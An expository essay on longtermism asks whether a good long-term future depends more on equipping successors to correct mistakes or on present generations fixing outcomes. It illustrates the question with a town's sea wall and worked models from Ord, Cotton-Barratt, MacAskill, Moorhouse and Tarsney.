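# Whether a good long-term future depends on what successors inherit or on what the present controls

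## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers disagree about how people today could make the long-term future go well. Some argue that no generation can produce a very good future by its own decisions, because too much depends on whether later people find and correct earlier mistakes and keep improving things. If they are right, what people today pass on may matter more than what they decide. Related problems arise in economics, over how much one generation should save for the next, and in constitutional law, over how far a constitution may bind people not yet born.

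A small example shows most of the difficulty. A generation lives in a town behind a sea wall, and the sea is rising. It can leave its successors (whoever makes the decisions after it) a finished wall, or engineers and a fund to rebuild the wall as they see fit, or a law that fixes the wall's height. It could do some of each, but money is short, and somebody eventually has to ask how high the wall should be.

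Nobody knows how high the sea will rise. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2024), puts the likely rise in global sea level by 2100 at 0.28 to 0.55 metres if greenhouse gas emissions are very low and 0.63 to 1.01 metres if they are very high, compared with the average for 1995–2014. Its ranges for 2300 are far wider, at 0.3 to 3.1 metres with low emissions and 1.7 to 6.8 metres with very high ones. *Past and future sea level rise*, from Britain's Met Office, describes an unlikely but possible rise of about 15 metres by 2300. An extra metre of wall therefore covers nearly the whole likely range for this century, but by 2300 it might be three times what the town needs or a seventh of it. Part of that spread comes from ice sheets that scientists understand poorly, and part comes from emissions, so later people will help decide how high the water gets.

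### Five terms

*Direct control* means fixing a later outcome by a present decision, without relying on successors' judgement. The finished wall comes closest to this because it keeps the water out whether or not the next residents understand tides. Once the concrete cracks, though, the wall depends on someone noticing the damage.

*Inheritance* is everything successors receive: resources, knowledge, institutions, values and open options. It includes the wall, the fund, the engineers, a century of tide records and the local habit of taking floods seriously. It also includes an empty strip of land behind the wall, because successors could build a wider wall there.

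*Steering capacity* is successors' ability and motivation to notice mistakes, judge what is better and act on it. In the town, someone has to read the tide gauges and work out that the wall is too low, and the council has to care enough to raise the money. Residents who know the wall will fail but vote for a new stadium instead have the ability without the motivation, so better engineering education would not help them much.

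A *constraint* is anything the present generation does that removes an option from its successors or makes it harder to take, and *discretion* is the range of choices that a constraint leaves open. A law requiring the wall to be exactly four metres high leaves no discretion over height, while a law requiring at least four metres lets successors build higher. A constraint need not be a law, or even deliberate. If the present generation covers the empty strip with houses, its successors can widen the wall only by demolishing homes, which may be harder than repealing a law.

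The terms overlap. The law that fixes the wall's height is both a constraint and part of the inheritance, and if it stays in force and the town obeys it, it also gives the present direct control over the wall. A law that protects the rebuilding fund from raids takes an option away from the next council but may leave the council after that better able to act.

### Longtermism and the value of a trajectory

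Much of the writing on this question comes from longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) defines this roughly as the view that improving the long-term future, which may mean thousands or millions of years, is a key moral priority of our time. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defines strong longtermism as the view that impact on the far future, from perhaps a century out, is the most important feature of our actions today.

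The case for longtermism starts with the number of future people. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion. To this they add the moral premise that a joy or an agony counts the same whenever it occurs, and the empirical premise that some present actions have foreseeable effects very far in the future. They illustrate the empirical premise with a golf ball that the wind blows about a green. Its position from minute to minute is unpredictable, but once it drops into a hole it stays there. Human extinction is one such hole. Dropping into a hole represents lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. People can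 care about the sea wall without accepting any of this, simply out of concern for their grandchildren. Longtermism raises the stakes, and it depends heavily on the empirical premise.

To compare actions whose effects last for such different lengths of time, one needs a common measure. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, proposes one. He treats the trajectory, the path over time of how good things are for humanity and whatever comes after it, as a curve on a graph. Time runs along the bottom. The height of the curve at a moment t is v(t), the value of humanity's situation at that moment. If the future ends τ years from now, its total value V is the area under the curve:

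V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

where v̄ is the curve's average height. An action replaces the old curve with a new one, and the value of the action is the area between the two. Stretches where the new curve runs higher count in its favour, and stretches where it runs lower count against it. Ord applies no discount for distance in time, so a good year ten thousand years from now adds as much area as an equally good year now.

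Suppose the finished wall protects the town from floods for a hundred years. Then the sea tops it, and the residents move inland, as they would have done anyway. On the graph, the new curve is higher than the old one by a small amount, δv, for a century and then rejoins it, so the area between the curves is 100 × δv. Now suppose the wall also saves a painting of which no copy exists, and the world is better by δv for as long as the painting hangs somewhere. If it hangs until the end of the curve, that gain is worth τ × δv, which is ten thousand times as much if the future lasts a million years.

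Ord calls a permanent improvement of fixed size a "gain". He roughly defines a change as "lasting" if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's whole future, which would be 100,000 years for a million-year future. No sea wall will last that long. The painting might, but only if generation after generation of curators wants to keep it.

A change can also last for ever yet add fairly little value. If everything that was going to happen happens a year sooner, the new curve differs from the old one at nearly every point, but its area grows only by about one year's worth of the difference between the final height and today's. This gain doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. If humanity's end also comes a year sooner, the change deletes a year at today's level. By contrast, the value of an enhancement, Ord's name for a change that makes every later moment better by some percentage, grows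 with both the length of the future and its average height. His possible examples include improvements in moral understanding or moral motivation, which would lead people to produce systematically better outcomes. Such improvements are close to what steering capacity means here, which suggests why someone who compares futures by the area under the curve might prefer the engineers to the concrete.

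However, Ord points out that the improvement might have happened anyway, which is a difficulty for both gains and enhancements. If the next generation would have built the same wall twenty years later, the strip is twenty years long, however good the wall is. The same applies to an engineering school that the next generation would have founded itself. Estimating the value of a present action in this framework therefore requires forecasting what successors would have done without it.

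The framework has limits that affect how it applies to the wall. It requires value to be at least roughly a quantity, each part of which can be assigned to a date. Someone who judges a future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live cannot use it, since that average belongs to no particular time. In its basic form, the framework compares two definite curves, but the town faces a range of possible sea levels and would have to weight areas by their probabilities. Ord leaves that extension for later work. He also says the method measures only value, so it cannot account for personal freedoms or unbreakable rules if these matter in their own right. A resident who objects that the dead have no right to fix the height of her wall may be raising a point that the framework cannot measure.

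### Three claims that are easy to run together

This report distinguishes three claims. Dependence is the claim that the future's value depends on what successors choose. Investment is the claim that the present should invest in their capacity to choose well, and freedom is the claim that the present should leave them free to choose. Each sounds like a restatement of the one before, so it is tempting to infer investment from dependence and freedom from investment.

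Dependence is a claim about cause and effect, and it can be true even if the successors are bad. Suppose the next council is incompetent. It stops reading the tide gauges, lets the engineers leave and spends the rebuilding fund on a promenade, and one winter the sea comes over the wall. The town floods because of the council's choices, and a better council would have kept it dry, so dependence is as true here as it would be under a wise council. Yet leaving the council free is what ruined the town. A law that kept the fund out of its reach would have done better, and so, perhaps, would a crude law about the wall's height. For anyone who expects bad successors, dependence is a reason to limit what they can do.

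With a competent council, the same facts support the opposite conclusion. The founders fix the wall's height at four metres, using the best estimates of their day, but a five-metre wall turns out to be necessary. The engineers know this and the fund is full, but the law forbids them to build higher. Dependence is equally true in both towns, but they differ in how well the successors' judgement compares with the founders' estimate.

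The same point applies at the largest scale. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Beyond Maxipok* that a great future would almost certainly need a good reflective process to steer towards it. He adds that other kinds of reflection could end up in charge. A thoughtful dictatorship that misses what is valuable might control the world, or a "thoughtful paperclipper", his shorthand for an intelligence that reasons well in the service of a worthless aim. In either case, he expects the reflection of whoever is in control to determine everything that follows. Dependence would then be complete, but the future would still be mediocre or worse.

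Dependence is not a truism either. It fails if the sea rises fifteen metres and no wall anyone could build would help. It also fails if the present generation causes human extinction, since that leaves no one to depend on. Between those extremes, dependence comes in degrees, and how much of the outcome depends on later choices is a question of fact.

Even if a good long-term future depends on successors' ability to steer it, that alone doesn't justify investing in that ability. The present generation must also be able to improve it enough to justify spending money that could have gone to other things, such as construction. It also needs some assurance that successors will use their abilities for decent ends, since a paperclip maximizer can be highly skilled and still pursue a bad goal.

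Investment in successors can also come with limits on their freedom. William MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a society equipped to steer itself towards a near-best future. He would keep a wide variety of futures open and cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. He would also constrain later people by providing enough stability that they cannot easily overturn the structures that make all this possible. Greaves and MacAskill similarly combine investment with constraint. They imagine a society setting up a sovereign wealth fund now that pays out whenever a good enough chance to benefit the far future appears. Because a later government might use the money badly, they would write the fund's mission into the constitution. Successors get the resources and have to find the opportunities, but they may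 not change the purpose. In the town, this would be a rebuilding fund that the council can spend only on sea defences, but on any it chooses.

One can also hold the freedom claim without the other two. A resident might think that each generation has a right to govern itself, even badly, and she would not change her mind if she learned that the next council would govern poorly. Evidence that a council is incompetent weakens the case for freedom only for people who value freedom as a means to a good outcome.

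### Who counts as a successor

Successors are whoever makes the decisions after the present decision-makers. In the town, the first of them are already alive and at school. They will disagree about the wall, some will have far more say than others, and they will have successors of their own, whom they too may equip or bind. The decisions also affect people who are not successors, such as an infant who drowns in the flood without ever having had a say about the wall.

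Some sources extend the group beyond human beings. Greaves and MacAskill use the word "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones, and the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, mentions "digitally intelligent descendants" in describing the view. Both passages concern who will exist and whose lives count, but several longtermist authors think artificial minds might also make decisions. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves and colleagues expect that advanced artificial agents may come to make important decisions for individuals and governments, and that such agents could endure indefinitely because their code can be copied. An essay in Forethought's newsletter considers handing decisions to artificial minds that pursue the good. It answers the worry that their values would be alien by arguing that human values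 will probably change a great deal over long periods anyway.

Artificial minds also make it harder to tell a successor from a constraint. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who, before he dies, passes control of society to a superintelligent system hard-coded with his goals. They call the system his successor, and it would make the decisions after him. But if it can never revise those goals, he still decides the largest questions, much as the town's founders still decide the height of the wall through a law that nobody can repeal.

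## Why a very good future would need successors who can improve it

A leader who hard-codes his goals into the system that succeeds him is betting that they are the right goals. Cotton-Barratt's argument in *Beyond Maxipok* implies that he will almost certainly lose the bet, because a near-best future takes more correct decisions than luck is likely to supply. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A future close to the best that humanity could reach requires a great many decisions to come out right.
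2. All of them, or even nearly all, are vanishingly unlikely to come out right by chance.
3. So nearly every near-best future is one in which some decision-making process gets things right systematically.
4. People running such a process would care about who decides after them. They would try to pass on decision-making at least as good as their own and to avoid major traps, so a good process tends to last once it is in charge.

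The conclusion that most near-best futures would come from a good process rather than chance also requires an assumption that Cotton-Barratt states separately, which is that a good process is not itself extremely unlikely. If good processes were rarer than extraordinary luck, most near-best futures would result from luck.

The argument relies on a rough sketch of how good the future might be, judged by a broadly consequentialist standard that he might come to endorse on reflection. In this sketch, many futures are close to worthless, and another sizeable group are great and about equally good. He expects the great futures to be similar in value because a process reliable enough to produce one would probably get nearly every decision right, so what it achieved would depend mainly on the resources within its reach. He considers hellish futures possible but unlikely, and thinks the merely fine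 and merely bad ones matter little by comparison. He mostly accepts that good processes would converge on the same moral views, but the argument requires only that someone today has no reason to prefer one adequate process to another.

### An illustration with twenty decisions

Suppose, for illustration, that a near-best future requires twenty independent decisions to all go right, and that each has a 0.5 chance of doing so. The chance that all twenty go right is about one in a million. If successors later correct nine in ten errors, each decision has a 0.95 chance of ending up right (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), and the chance that all twenty do rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

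Suppose also that successors this capable appear in only one future in a hundred. Out of a million futures, 10,000 have them, and about 3,600 of those are near-best. Of the other 990,000, about one is near-best by luck. More than 99.9% of near-best futures therefore have such successors, even though only 1% of all futures do.

The result depends heavily on how good the successors are at catching errors. If they catch half of them, the chance that all twenty decisions come out right is about 0.3%. If they catch 99 in 100, it rises to 90%. Cotton-Barratt's expectation that a good process would get nearly everything right therefore assumes that the process catches almost every error, or that it gets better at catching them over time.

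By the same arithmetic, a founding generation that got each decision right 95% of the time would do just as well without any successors to correct it. But no generation has shown anything like that accuracy on moral questions. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank by birth. Often these arrangements weren't obviously wrong to people at the time, even to the victims. Some of the questions that might matter most to the future are also very new, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that others haven't occurred to anyone yet, so the present generation cannot settle them.

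### Two horizons and a basin

Even someone who accepts all this can't just aim at a near-best future, because nobody can see far enough ahead to tell which actions lead there. Cotton-Barratt describes two limits on how far ahead people can see. The *planning horizon* is roughly how far ahead people can normally make sensible plans and prepare for specific events. It varies with the subject and the planner, but he thinks it is usually less than twenty years away. Beyond the *foresight horizon*, people mostly cannot predict the effects of their actions at all. He finds it hard to reason about anything more than a thousand years away, and the foresight horizon may be much closer than that, especially if technological progress speeds up.

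The council of the town behind the sea wall can order floodgates for a storm it expects within the decade. For the year 2200, it can make only broader preparations, such as training engineers. It can predict almost nothing about the year 5000, except where an earlier outcome is permanent. If humanity is extinct by 2200, for example, it will still be extinct in 5000.

Extinction is like the hole that catches the golf ball. Cotton-Barratt calls it a basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems for a set of starting points that all lead to the same resting state. Such basins help explain the reasoning behind Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to help humanity in the long run should concentrate on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin. If the effects of everything else fade over time, people can at least try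 to keep humanity out of the catastrophic basin.

Cotton-Barratt adds a second basin. He expects that if a good enough process of reflection takes charge, with a good enough starting point, it will eventually reach something great. He calls the region where this holds the *basin of good reflective governance*. The process doesn't have to be excellent at first, as long as it is good enough to lead to an excellent one. It also doesn't have to be a distinct phase of history, since new questions might keep arising into the deep future.

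That leaves people today with two aims, avoiding the catastrophic basin and reaching the good one. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates how much might be at stake in each. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is worth on average 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Nobody can do either completely, and MacAskill concedes that improving the quality of the future is probably harder than improving the odds of survival.

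Cotton-Barratt wants humanity to enter the good basin before the foresight horizon, while people can still influence whether it does. But he thinks it would be premature to rush there within the planning horizon, because he doesn't know enough about what belongs in the basin. He is confident that a good process needs some principles of good thinking and some foundational moral values, but he cannot list everything it needs. A society that committed itself to one version now might leave something out and have no way to notice. He worries less about including too much, since good reflection can discard what turns out not to matter, although he allows that some ingredients might be "cancerous" and distort the process from inside. For now he prefers to shift background conditions in helpful directions, such as towards truth-seeking and cooperation, and to study what good reflective governance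 would involve. MacAskill likewise thinks committing today to any particular vision of an ideal future would be a great mistake.

The width of the basin matters a great deal, but Cotton-Barratt offers little evidence about it. He leans towards thinking it isn't vanishingly narrow, because he doubts that other people's values would seem as alien to him as a paperclip maximizer's, but he says this is an intuition and not a carefully reasoned argument. If he is wrong, a society could value truth and cooperation, reflect for centuries and still end up with a mediocre future.

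### How much has to go right

The argument depends heavily on how many decisions matter. If five matter instead of twenty, coin-tossing gets them all right one time in 32. If capable successors still appear in only one future in a hundred, about 31,000 futures in every million are near-best by luck and fewer than 8,000 because successors corrected mistakes. On these assumptions, correction accounts for most near-best futures only when eight or more decisions matter.

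In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. They assign values between extinction (0) and the best feasible future (1) by comparing gambles. A future exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction has a value of 0.3.

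Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They argue that this future, which many readers would call near-best, could still fall far short of the best possible. If total wellbeing is what counts, a civilisation that stays around one star forgoes nearly all the wellbeing it could have created. If wellbeing counts only above some critical level, creating vast numbers of people whose lives are only moderately good could be a mistake. Often no option is safe on most reasonable moral views. For example, a society that lets people own digital minds might wrong most of the beings in it, while one that gives those minds the vote might hand them control, which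 would be a disaster on any view that attaches special importance to human values.

A single mistake can do this much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, which sounds like a good future, but their product is 0.021. In the pair's toy model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ, which halves with every added factor. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half of that, or 0.24.

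This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the factors multiply. Suppose instead that each of the twenty decisions, if made correctly, adds a twentieth of the total value. Deciding by coin toss then gets at least ten right, enough for a mostly-great future, 59% of the time. A near-best future needs at least eighteen right, which happens only about once in 5,000 times with coin tosses but 92% of the time with successors who catch nine errors in ten. So someone who thinks the factors add up can still accept that near-best futures need steering, but will think that far less is lost without it.

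Moorhouse and MacAskill support the product with examples. A person with good health, friends and work but severe depression is one problem away from an excellent life, yet may be little better off than average. That seems right for depression, but it's less clear for something like an unwise policy on space settlement, which might spoil only one part of the future. The toy model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below zero.

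### Fussy and easygoing views

Whether near-best futures are rare also depends on the moral view used to judge them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if only a narrow set of futures is mostly great by its standard, and *easygoing* if a wide set is. Their test assumes that humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. A view is fussy if a mostly-great future is very unlikely under those conditions, say below 1%.

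Under total utilitarianism, the value humanity can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even filling all 20 billion galaxies with pleasant lives would miss most of the value if the best uses of resources are many times better than ordinary good uses, as the best experiences seem to be many times better than pleasant ones.

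One could try to avoid this conclusion by putting a ceiling on value. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would probably make no practical difference. The universe is so large, and so likely to contain other civilisations, that humanity can add only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small part of a smooth curve, value would still rise almost in proportion to what humanity adds. For the ceiling to matter, it would have to apply to the difference humanity makes and be low enough for humanity to get near it.

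Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose the first unit of good gets a future halfway to the ceiling, each further unit covers half the remaining distance, and bad things count against the future in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future containing ten units of good and one of bad with a future containing five of good and none of bad. If we apply the ceiling to good and bad separately, the mixed future scores 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 and the pure one scores 0.969. If we subtract the bad first and apply the ceiling to the remaining nine units, the mixed future scores 0.998, while the pure one still scores 0.969.

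Separate accounting is fussy in its own way. If a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, then one star system's worth of misery does as much harm as that utopia does good, and it would put an otherwise perfect civilisation of billions of galaxies below the mostly-great line. Subtracting the bad from the good first gives the only easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, and they don't think much of it. On this view, a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness are about as good as extinction, but adding a single happy star system makes the whole mostly great. Views based only on humanity's contribution can also rank one option below another that is no more likely to reach any given level of overall goodness.

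Cotton-Barratt's argument is much weaker for anyone who holds the easygoing view. Wealth and ordinary freedoms might then deliver most of what matters, and successors would need to keep things running more than to uncover deep mistakes. The fussy views also have awkward consequences. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, people should hope for a coin toss between that future and extinction rather than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is hard to believe, and add that hoping for an outcome does not by itself entitle anyone to gamble on it with other people's lives.

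People who are unsure which view is right also have to decide how to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is equally confident in three views, an unbounded one on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two bounded ones on which it is worth 0.8. The plain average is about 0.53, just over the mostly-great line. They reject this method because it treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to respond by cutting the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other methods more plausible, and these give the unbounded view more influence, but they call the whole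 subject very thorny and draw no strong conclusions.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that saying a future achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value can make it sound barren, when it might be far better than today's world. Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns the very best futures, and a future that is wonderful but not among the best might require much less of successors.

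### When decisions stand or fall together

Real decisions are often correlated. A society that thinks clearly about the suffering of animals may well think clearly about digital minds too. Suppose there are twenty decisions to make. In one future in ten, a shared culture gives each decision a 0.95 chance of being right, and in the other nine the chance is 0.45. Averaged over all ten futures, each decision is still right half the time. But all twenty are right in about one future in 28, even with no later correction.

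Whether this harms the argument depends on what the decisions have in common. If they all come from a habit of careful thought, the society already has the systematic good judgement that Cotton-Barratt says great futures require, and the example supports him. A shared cause unrelated to anyone's judgement, such as rising wealth, would be more damaging. Wealth might end poverty, war and factory farming together without anyone setting out to do good.

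Moorhouse and MacAskill take this possibility seriously. They answer that wealth doesn't settle how many people there should be or what humanity owes to digital minds, and that rich, contented people could get such questions wrong without noticing. In their sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they argue that if the target is narrow, futures in which no one aims at what is good overall are unlikely to be even mostly great. Someone with an easygoing view doesn't accept that the target is narrow, so this answer will not persuade them.

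Failures of correction can also have a common cause. The illustration assumed that successors who catch nine errors in ten miss the tenth at random. But if everyone in their society shares the same blind spots, they might catch every error on eighteen of the twenty subjects and none on the other two. They would still catch nine in ten on average, but the chance that all twenty decisions end up right would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. More checking by the same sort of people would not raise that chance, but people with different blind spots could catch some of the errors the others miss. A society with one set of opinions therefore has a reason to tolerate people who hold others.

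### A good state that nobody steers

A society could get all twenty decisions right by luck and then freeze, perhaps through laws that no one can repeal, with its members never reflecting on anything again. As long as nothing new comes up, their world is as good as one in which people reflect constantly. A good reflective process is therefore not strictly necessary for a near-best future.

The counterexample works, but it needs a great deal of luck. The society has to get everything right and then freeze at exactly that point. Good societies are no more likely to freeze than bad ones, so if a million societies toss their twenty coins and freeze, about 999,999 of them preserve at least one mistake for good. People in the lucky society can't tell that they got everything right, because checking would require the reflection they have given up. But if they don't freeze, a later generation may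 reopen a question that luck had settled correctly and get it wrong.

Circumstances change as well. A four-metre wall may be the right height when the founders pass their law, but it will become too low as the sea keeps rising. A frozen society would remain near-best only if its rules already contained the right response to everything that would ever happen to it.

In a more plausible version, which relies less on luck, a society might reflect well for several centuries, find the answers and only then fix them in place. Good judgement made that future great, but once the answers are fixed, it no longer needs successors who can improve it. Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't rule this out. He thinks reflection might never end, because new questions might keep arising, but he presents this only as a possibility. His argument shows that good judgement is needed at some point, so leaving room for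 revision is most valuable while the important questions are still open.

He also considers a partial freeze, in which people permanently rule out certain dangers without committing to any direction. He guesses that this would usually be no better than reducing those dangers by ordinary means. He suspects that most stable arrangements other than good reflective governance would end up preventing people from reconsidering.

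### Careful processes with bad aims

Cotton-Barratt expects a good process to last because the people running it would want capable successors, but anyone with long-range aims wants capable successors who share them. The thoughtful dictator and the thoughtful paperclipper would choose and train their heirs with equal care, and Cotton-Barratt treats their regimes as basins too, from which he doesn't expect the world to escape. His claim about persistence is therefore no reason to expect good reflection to win, though it makes it more important which kind of process is established first. In a March 2025 note in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, he describes the situation as "sort of a race" between good processes and bad ones. Preventing a takeover by artificial intelligence or a group of people is one way to stop a bad process from winning, although he notes that a takeover could still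 lead to a good one.

Good reflection may even be less stable than a dictator's aims, because a dictator who never reviews his aims has one less way of losing them. People who honestly re-examine their aims might come to doubt any of them, including the aim of passing on honest re-examination. Perhaps good reasons would always lead them back to that aim, but Cotton-Barratt doesn't defend this hope at length. It is also hard to produce capable successors, since a generation can misjudge what its heirs will need.

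It's also possible that no single process ends up in charge. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against Dichotomy, their name for the view that most possible futures are either near-worthless or near-best. They object that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If people with excellent judgement controlled half the galaxies and people with worthless aims controlled the rest, the future would be about half as good as it could have been, on a view like total utilitarianism. That future would be roughly mostly great, even though no good process controlled all of it.

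In a reply collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt grants the half-and-half case but defends the weaker claim that most of the things people could lock in, if they predictably led away from the best outcomes, would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. *Beyond Maxipok* had set divided futures aside as fairly improbable because the groups could trade with one another. Much of this dispute is about whether reducing existential risk should dominate everything else. It barely affects the argument about near-best futures, since a future with half of the best feasible value isn't near-best. But someone content with half could reasonably settle for good judgement in part of the world.

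### "Almost certainly needed"

Cotton-Barratt concludes that a great future would almost certainly need a good reflective process. In the illustration, the corresponding result is that more than 99.9% of near-best futures contain successors who catch nine errors in ten. The lucky frozen society shows that such a process isn't strictly necessary, but this is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's claim, which allows exceptions.

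Whether good successors are sufficient depends instead on what share of the futures with good successors turn out near-best. In the illustration that share is only 36%, and it would be lower if a disaster beyond the successors' control could ruin the future even when they did everything right.

The argument also doesn't imply that near-best futures are improbable. As *Convergence and Compromise* points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because people designed them. Near-best futures were rare in the illustration largely because only one future in a hundred had capable successors. If half had them, about 18% of futures would be near-best.

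The same numbers can be used to make a rough comparison between equipping successors and deciding for them. At the start, about 3,600 futures in a million are near-best. Doubling the share of futures with capable successors, from one in a hundred to two, doubles that number. If the present generation instead settles one of the twenty decisions permanently, and is certain to choose correctly, the number rises by only about 5%. If its choice is no better than a coin toss, the number falls by nearly half, because successors can no longer repair a mistake. In futures with capable successors, a permanent decision helps only if the present generation is more than 95% likely to be right. Where successors would catch no errors, making the decision permanent does no harm, and deciding now helps whenever the present generation's judgement is better than a coin toss.

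## How much one generation can do if the next does not follow

A permanent decision affects the whole future, but few decisions are permanent. *Wash-out* is the fading of an action's predictable effects over time. Suppose the founders of the town behind the sea wall set up an engineering school, and each generation passes on 90% of what it received from them. After ten generations, 35% of the founders' teaching remains, and after twenty, 12%. Even if the school never closes, the founders' teaching summed over all generations is only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten generations' worth. If each generation passed on 99%, then 82% would remain after twenty generations, and the total would be a hundred generations' worth.

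Teachers also learn things for themselves. Suppose the founders' knowledge scores 100, and each later generation keeps 90% of what it receives and adds 5 points. The score falls towards 50, where each generation loses as much as it adds, and is 56 after twenty generations. If the founders had started with 200, it would be 68. If they had started with 100 but taught their successors to add 10 points instead of 5, it would be 100. Doubling the successors' rate of discovery therefore leaves the twentieth generation with more knowledge than doubling the founders' knowledge does, provided the higher rate lasts.

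### Tarsney's model of fading influence

A 10% loss per generation can mean that each generation loses a tenth of what remains, or that each has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. The expected amount left is the same either way. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022) considers the second, sudden kind of loss. He looks at attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there, when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. His main example is preventing human extinction.

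Later events can cancel the difference in two ways. They can ruin the better state, as when humanity survives one danger and dies in the next. They can also bring about the improvement without any help, as when another intelligent species evolves after humans have gone. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events". If they arrive at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the attempt is:

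EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the attempt raises the probability that the world is in the better state at t = 0, which Tarsney sets a thousand years from now. The term v(t) is how much better that state is, per year, at time t.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries, where he estimates it would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. He mostly picks numbers unfavourable to longtermism. To estimate p, the amount by which the $1 million raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years, he supposes that all human labour over that period could raise the chance by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

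If people stay on Earth and life there remains about as valuable as today, preventing extinction is the better choice only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or one nullifying event every 83 million years. If they settle other stars, they spread in every direction, so the amount at stake grows roughly with the cube of time and the threshold rises to about one event every 7,400 years. For the engineering school, a 10% loss per 25-year generation makes r about 0.0042 a year, which is some thirty times too high even for that threshold.

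But the thresholds depend on the other guesses. If $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as it does now, Tarsney gets a threshold of 0.006 a year even if no one settles other stars. A difference that faded as fast as the school's teaching would then meet that threshold.

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to settle on one value of r. Suppose someone thinks space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and that, if it does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as one event in a million years. On his conservative numbers, those small chances alone make preventing extinction worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programme. He concludes that longtermism survives this challenge for anyone willing to maximise expected value, but he is uneasy because most of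 the advantage may come from a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He also suspects that people should look ahead thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

Much of what r measures depends on successors, since it includes their wars and accidents. In the space-settlement version, cutting r from one event in 10,000 years to one in 100,000 raises the value of the attempt from about 3 times that of the public health programme to about 33,000 times. Making successors steady enough to lower r that much would therefore be very valuable. But Tarsney treats r as unaffected by the choice between the two programmes, so his model cannot include a lower r among the benefits of present action. He also expects reforms of institutions and values to wash out faster than the prevention of extinction, because later people can undo them easily or achieve them anyway.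 This is a serious problem for investing in successors, since the investment can be lost without a catastrophe, as when a school closes.

### A constant risk in every century

A simpler model shows what successors contribute. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and each carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing has any value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

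V = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)V = V − (1 − r). Solving for V gives V = (1 − r)/r. At r = 10%, that is 0.9/0.1, or 9 centuries.

Suppose the present generation removes this century's risk entirely. This century then counts in full, and the people alive at its end have the same prospects as people had at its start, which are worth 9. The total is 1 + 9 = 10. If the present generation only halves this century's risk, to 5%, there is a 95% chance of getting those 10 centuries, so the total is 9.5. Halving the risk in every century lowers r to 5%, and the formula gives 0.95/0.05 = 19.

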